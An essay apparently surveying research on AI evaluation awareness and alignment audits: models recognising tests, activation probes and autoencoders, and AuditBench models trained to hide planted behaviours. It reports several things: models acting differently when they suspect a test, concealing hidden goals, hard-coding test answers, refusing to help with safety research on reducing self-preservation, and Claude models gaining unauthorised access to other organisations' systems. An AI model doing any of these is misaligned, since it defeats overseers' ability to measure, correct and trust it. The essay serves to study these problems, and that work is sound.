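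Suppose the assistant helps to hide a payment 1 per cent of the time when it classifies the request as a test, and 10 per cent of the time when it classifies it as real work. It correctly identifies 90 per cent of tests, and mistakes 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of 1.9 per cent, but the rate in the office will be about 9.6 per cent. As with the lava grids that always had guardrails, running more tests wouldn't bring the measured rate closer to the rate in the office.

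A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use, and this affects all three kinds of test. On a capability benchmark, it might try harder than usual, look for weaknesses in the scoring, or deliberately do badly. On a refusal test, it might refuse more. In a choice experiment, it might answer a recognisable questionnaire consistently and then follow other priorities when doing real tasks. Measuring activations doesn't automatically help, because the model may also have recognised the test while its activations were being recorded.

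### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising an evaluation, saying so, and acting on it. The office assistant might write "these suppliers look invented" and then place the order as usual, or it might order more carefully without mentioning its suspicion.

Evaluators can most easily estimate how often a model recognises a test by counting how often it says so, but that count may be far too low. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tests whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, found that the models very rarely mentioned being tested. It adds that they were probably sometimes aware of the test without mentioning it.

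Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they state that they are being tested. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research edited models' written reasoning in tests of covert misbehaviour. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed statements suspecting a test, and less common when they added such statements. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in openly available reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that models' abilities to recognise a test, act on that recognition and control it vary independently.

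Recognising a test may have a large effect on a model's behaviour even when deleting the sentence that mentions the test has a small one, because the model's activations may still encode the recognition. Steering changes the activations directly, and its effects on safety-related behaviour differ between models in both size and direction. An evaluator who finds that a model often mentions tests therefore can't assume that the model's results are too good, or correct them by a standard amount.

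### Realistic settings and suspicious tasks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, compared its own tests with records of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined four models from 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research. Another language model simulated the users and the results of the assistant's tool calls. The researchers closely imitated the tools and message format of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

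The deployment records came from the institute's staff, who use Claude Code for their own work. A model can become suspicious because the surroundings look fake or because the task looks like something that only a tester would ask. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues summarised the real tasks and ran them again in the simulated environment:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
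| Staff using Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same tasks run again | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | Sensitive | Simulated |

They measured prompted awareness in two ways. In one, they gave a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. In the other, they gave it a single transcript to treat as a conversation it had just taken part in, then asked whether that conversation was an evaluation.

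When the models compared real and simulated versions of ordinary work, most did worse than chance. The early version of Opus 4.5 did best, with 62 per cent correct, so the simulated surroundings were evidently convincing. But the models could tell the sabotage tests from the staff's real work, and their explanations often described the situation as unusually sensitive or high-stakes.

Souly and colleagues point out that a deployed model given an equally sensitive task might also suspect a test, in which case the test would still represent real use. This holds only if the suspicion is about equally common in both settings, and the study has no records of sensitive tasks in a real environment to check this.

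The researchers also counted unprompted awareness, meaning any mention of a possible test in a model's reasoning or replies:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |
| Early Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7% | 17.1% |

Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, although it was slightly better at identifying them when asked. An evaluator who relied on unprompted mentions would have thought Opus 4.5 was less aware of tests. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the institute couldn't read its reasoning. Models also often raised the possibility of a test and later worked as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't establish that a model believed it was being tested.

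The model running the test could also rewind a conversation and try again, and it often did so when the tested model wrote that it suspected a test. The final versions of conversations therefore contained fewer such mentions, and an evaluator who read only those versions would underestimate the tested model's awareness of being tested.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but human reviewers checked a sample and judged every case in it to be a false alarm. The researchers acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

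Refusals gave the researchers a rare chance to compare tests with real use. In the tests, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often declined to help with safety research, for example when the aim was to reduce a model's self-preservation. Sonnet 4.5 also refused two real requests the researchers made in their own work. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that these refusals weren't just a reaction to being tested.

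### Awareness in the activations

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026), Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau compared six open models' internal representations of being tested to what the models write about it. They built a probe by averaging the difference in activations between the two prompts in each of 16 short pairs, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

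The researchers then applied the probe to real user messages and to questions from an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the probe rated a randomly chosen benchmark question as more test-like than a randomly chosen user message over 70 per cent of the time. A random direction didn't separate them in the same way. However, the probe did worse than chance at several other layers. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary messages in subject and style, so the probe might partly be detecting those differences.

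The models hardly ever wrote about being tested. A judge model gave at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses a score of zero for stated awareness. The correlation between the probe score and the judge's score was below 0.19 in every model, which is about what a random direction would produce.

Heidari and colleagues conclude that representing a test and mentioning one are only loosely connected, but their correlations would have been low in any case because the models mentioned tests so rarely. In the model that mentioned tests most, about 6 per cent of responses scored above zero. Even if all of these had come from the prompts with the most test-like probe scores, the correlation could have reached only about 0.4. For the model that mentioned tests least, the limit was about 0.07.

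Steering the activations towards "evaluator" raised the average score for stated awareness in all four models tested this way, by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about tests, even though it doesn't predict when the model will mention one by itself. The experiment didn't measure whether the models also behaved more safely.

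### Putting activations into words

A probe can only detect something that the researcher has already thought of. Anthropic developed a tool that doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes its two modules, which both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser takes the activations at one token and writes a short description of them. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original activations from that description alone.

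The researchers first trained both modules on summaries of text, so that the verbaliser would start with readable prose. They then rewarded the pair for accurate reconstruction, which they report as

score = 1 − average squared error ÷ average squared distance of the activations from their mean

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The finished tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

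The description has to carry information about the activations to score well, but some of its sentences may still be false. The verbaliser is a language model and can add plausible guesses, and training doesn't penalise false statements that don't harm the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which suggests that the verbaliser isn't relying mainly on a private code that only the reconstructor understands.

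Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check the descriptions' claims about the text the model was reading. According to The Decoder, claims about general themes were right about 64 per cent of the time, while claims about specific details, such as quotations or numbers, were right only 24 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several tokens.

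Another check uses the reconstructor to steer the model. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and usually wrote "mouse" or "house", though some of the lines were garbled. This is good evidence that the description captured a plan that affected the next line.

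### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, and could use this to blackmail him. In one transcript it chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

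Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, produced a description for each token, and had another model classify whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if at least one description did. The share of transcripts that met this standard exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. The share was 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

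The rule marks a transcript as aware if any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test, which could easily create false alarms. If each description had a 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would mark about 40 per cent of transcripts as aware. Mistakes are much rarer in records of real use, where the rule marked 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, both about designing evaluations, and under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

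Nobody can observe directly whether the model suspected a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measurement changes when the suspicion should:

| Comparison | Expected result | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations against real use | More awareness in evaluations | Low in real use; above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations |
| Steering towards or away from "this is a test" | Rises or falls with the direction | Moved as expected on all six evaluations in the main trial |
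| Prompts rewritten to sound more realistic | Falls | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences small enough to be chance |

These results make it very likely that the descriptions track something related to testing. They are weaker evidence that the model believed someone was testing it. The steering added activations taken from a prompt about testing, so we would expect a good verbaliser to mention testing whatever the model believed. On the capability benchmarks, the researchers also counted phrases such as "GPQA-style question", which refers to a set of science questions. A model could recognise that kind of question without believing that it was being tested.

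The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test, and the researchers recommend them only for comparisons. In the blackmail test, the tool detected less awareness than the model's own writing showed, because it sampled only 50 tokens of a very long response. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* gives a figure of about 29 per cent for unstated suspicion in behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, and the same caution applies to that figure.

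These measurements show whether a model recognises a test, but not whether it acts on that recognition. Researchers can study that question with a known answer by training a model to reveal its recognition through a harmless habit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that adds type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its code during evaluations but not in real use. If the type hints appear and the model has written nothing about a test, the researchers know that it has still treated the situation as one. Steering the model towards "real use" made the type hints less common.

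### Planting the answer

Researchers can test an auditing method by training a model to have a hidden habit or goal, giving the model to an investigator who doesn't know what they planted, and recording how often the investigator finds it. They can't calculate this detection rate for an ordinary model because nobody knows what there is to find.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with planted behaviours from Llama 3.3 70B. The 14 behaviours included flattery, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method.

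An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. It succeeded if any of the ten described that behaviour. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Asking the model to continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
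| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| One of these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. Tools that read or change activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training.

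How the researchers planted a behaviour affected success at least as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 per cent on models trained on documents with the milder method, and 22.2 per cent on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator didn't use well. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and describe several causes:

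- The investigator ignored the tool. It never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.
- The tool sent it in the wrong direction. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.
- The investigator couldn't turn a clue into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into recurring features, picked out features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator went on asking generic questions.

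A good clue could make an audit much more likely to succeed. In the model that favoured Anthropic researchers, ordinary chat rarely exposed the favouritism and none of the activation tools helped. But when the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on the versions with milder concealment training.

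These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, and an investigator that makes one correct guess may also have made nine wrong ones. To learn how often audits wrongly flag a model, the researchers would have to include models with nothing planted in them.

Another experiment shows how a behavioural audit can miss a change of known size. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. Readings from the model's activations shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, but its answers to questions about topics such as self-interest didn't shift until the share reached 90 per cent. When he switched off the model's reasoning, the answers shifted steadily too. Kaplan found no sign that test recognition explained the difference, since the questions that looked most like tests showed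 at least as much change as the others. An evaluator who tested the model only in its default setting, with reasoning on, would still have missed most of the effect.

### One motive behind 47 habits

A single goal behind many behaviours is harder to find than a single habit, and closer to a unified decision-making structure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried their tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues had built in 2025 to study how to find such a goal. Marks and colleagues intended the model's hidden motive to be doing whatever would score highly with a reward model, a network that companies often use during training to score a language model's answers. They trained Haiku on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and not to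 admit it.

The investigator, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause. Anthropic reports that it succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and no access to the training data, and in under 3 per cent with other tools. Typically, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of the activations that mentioned known reward model biases.

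The improvement is large, but the investigator still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The choice of layer also mattered, because descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular biases without connecting them to reward models. When the investigator could search the early training data, it often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave no further advantage.

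The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from activations, which the earlier rules undervalued. They checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports. The change seems reasonable, but it means the figures aren't comparable with those from earlier studies.

An investigator won by showing that the model had learned about its biases as a documented phenomenon. That is a little different from showing that one motive produced the behaviour, because a model could have 47 separate habits and also have learned about a document that lists them. The five biases left out of the second stage of training allow a check. The model should act on those too if its motive is to get high scores from reward models, but not if it has only the trained habits.

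### What a clean audit is worth

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. In a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company says it believes the model "does not have any significant coherent misaligned goals". It calls the model its best aligned so far, but says the model probably poses a greater alignment-related risk than any earlier one.

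The AI safety researcher Alexa Pan argued in July 2026 that developers haven't shown that their assessments would detect a coherent misaligned goal if a model had one. Her argument concerns how much anyone can conclude when an assessment finds nothing, and it doesn't assume that any current model has such a goal.

How much a clean audit result lowers the probability of a hidden goal depends on the audit's detection rate. Suppose that 10 per cent of comparable models had a hidden goal, and that the audit never raised a false alarm. If it detected 22 per cent of such goals, the average for the hardest group in AuditBench, a clean result would lower the probability from 10 to about 8 per cent. If it detected 87 per cent, as the best tool did in the easiest group, a clean result would lower it to about 1.4 per cent. Repeating the audit would help only if it didn't keep missing the same goals.

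A developer's real assessment may do better than these figures because it can combine skilled people, stronger investigators, training records and many kinds of test. Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams found the hidden motive in the earlier version of the reward model game. They also cite a 2025 study in which auditors who could only exchange messages with models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming. Neither result gives a detection rate for the full assessment of a new model.

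Later events support part of Pan's argument. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and reported that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It attributed some of the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, a later model, to biased reasoning and couldn't find a single root cause. The audits therefore missed a serious problem, but the incidents don't show that the problem was a coherent goal.

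The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, is confident that Anthropic's conclusion about this model is right, but thinks a model could pass all the evaluations with fairly simple strategies if training happened to produce them unnoticed. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* states that no study has demonstrated a persistent malign objective in a deployed frontier model. That is relevant evidence, but it has the same weakness as a clean audit, because nobody knows how likely those studies were to find such an objective.

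Pan's criticism seems right, though Anthropic can still reasonably report what it believes, and its belief may be correct. To show that its assessment supports the belief, Anthropic would need to run the same assessment on models with planted goals, without telling the assessors which models those were, and publish how many the assessors found.

### Planted goals and goals that arise in training

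Even a published detection rate would apply only to models like those in the trial. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because training for one narrow behaviour leaves a small, readable trace in the activations. A goal that developed gradually over a training run might be spread more widely. It might also lack an equivalent of the invented documents, which gave the models descriptions of their own behaviour that an auditor could draw out. Models trained on demonstrations instead of those documents were harder to audit.

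The planted behaviours also belong to a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers trained Llama to play this character, and told it during each audit that it was PRISM-4. Finding a planted behaviour shows what the model does in that role. A real goal might persist across roles, which could make it easier to notice, or it might appear only in a role that nobody tested.

In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than real ones. The researchers trained their models not to confess, which no ordinary developer would set out to do. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was obvious enough for people to notice.

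Current models may not have the kind of goal that these audits look for. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes much of today's misbehaviour to many motivations that happened to work well in training. On this view, a model often acts as if it wanted to appear successful, but no single notion of success drives it. Its misbehaviour would have no single root cause for an auditor to find, and a report of one hidden motive would be wrong. Trials of auditing methods should therefore include models with several unrelated habits as well as models with one goal, and score investigators on whether they can tell the two kinds apart.

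Accidental faults can also give audits a known answer, once their cause is found. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a request written in English. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user's native language was Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the request into English but left the reply in the original language. They later confirmed this by finding such examples in the training data. Giving a collection of similar cases to investigators who didn't know the cause would test auditing methods on behaviour that arose in ordinary training, although a language mix-up is much simpler than a goal.
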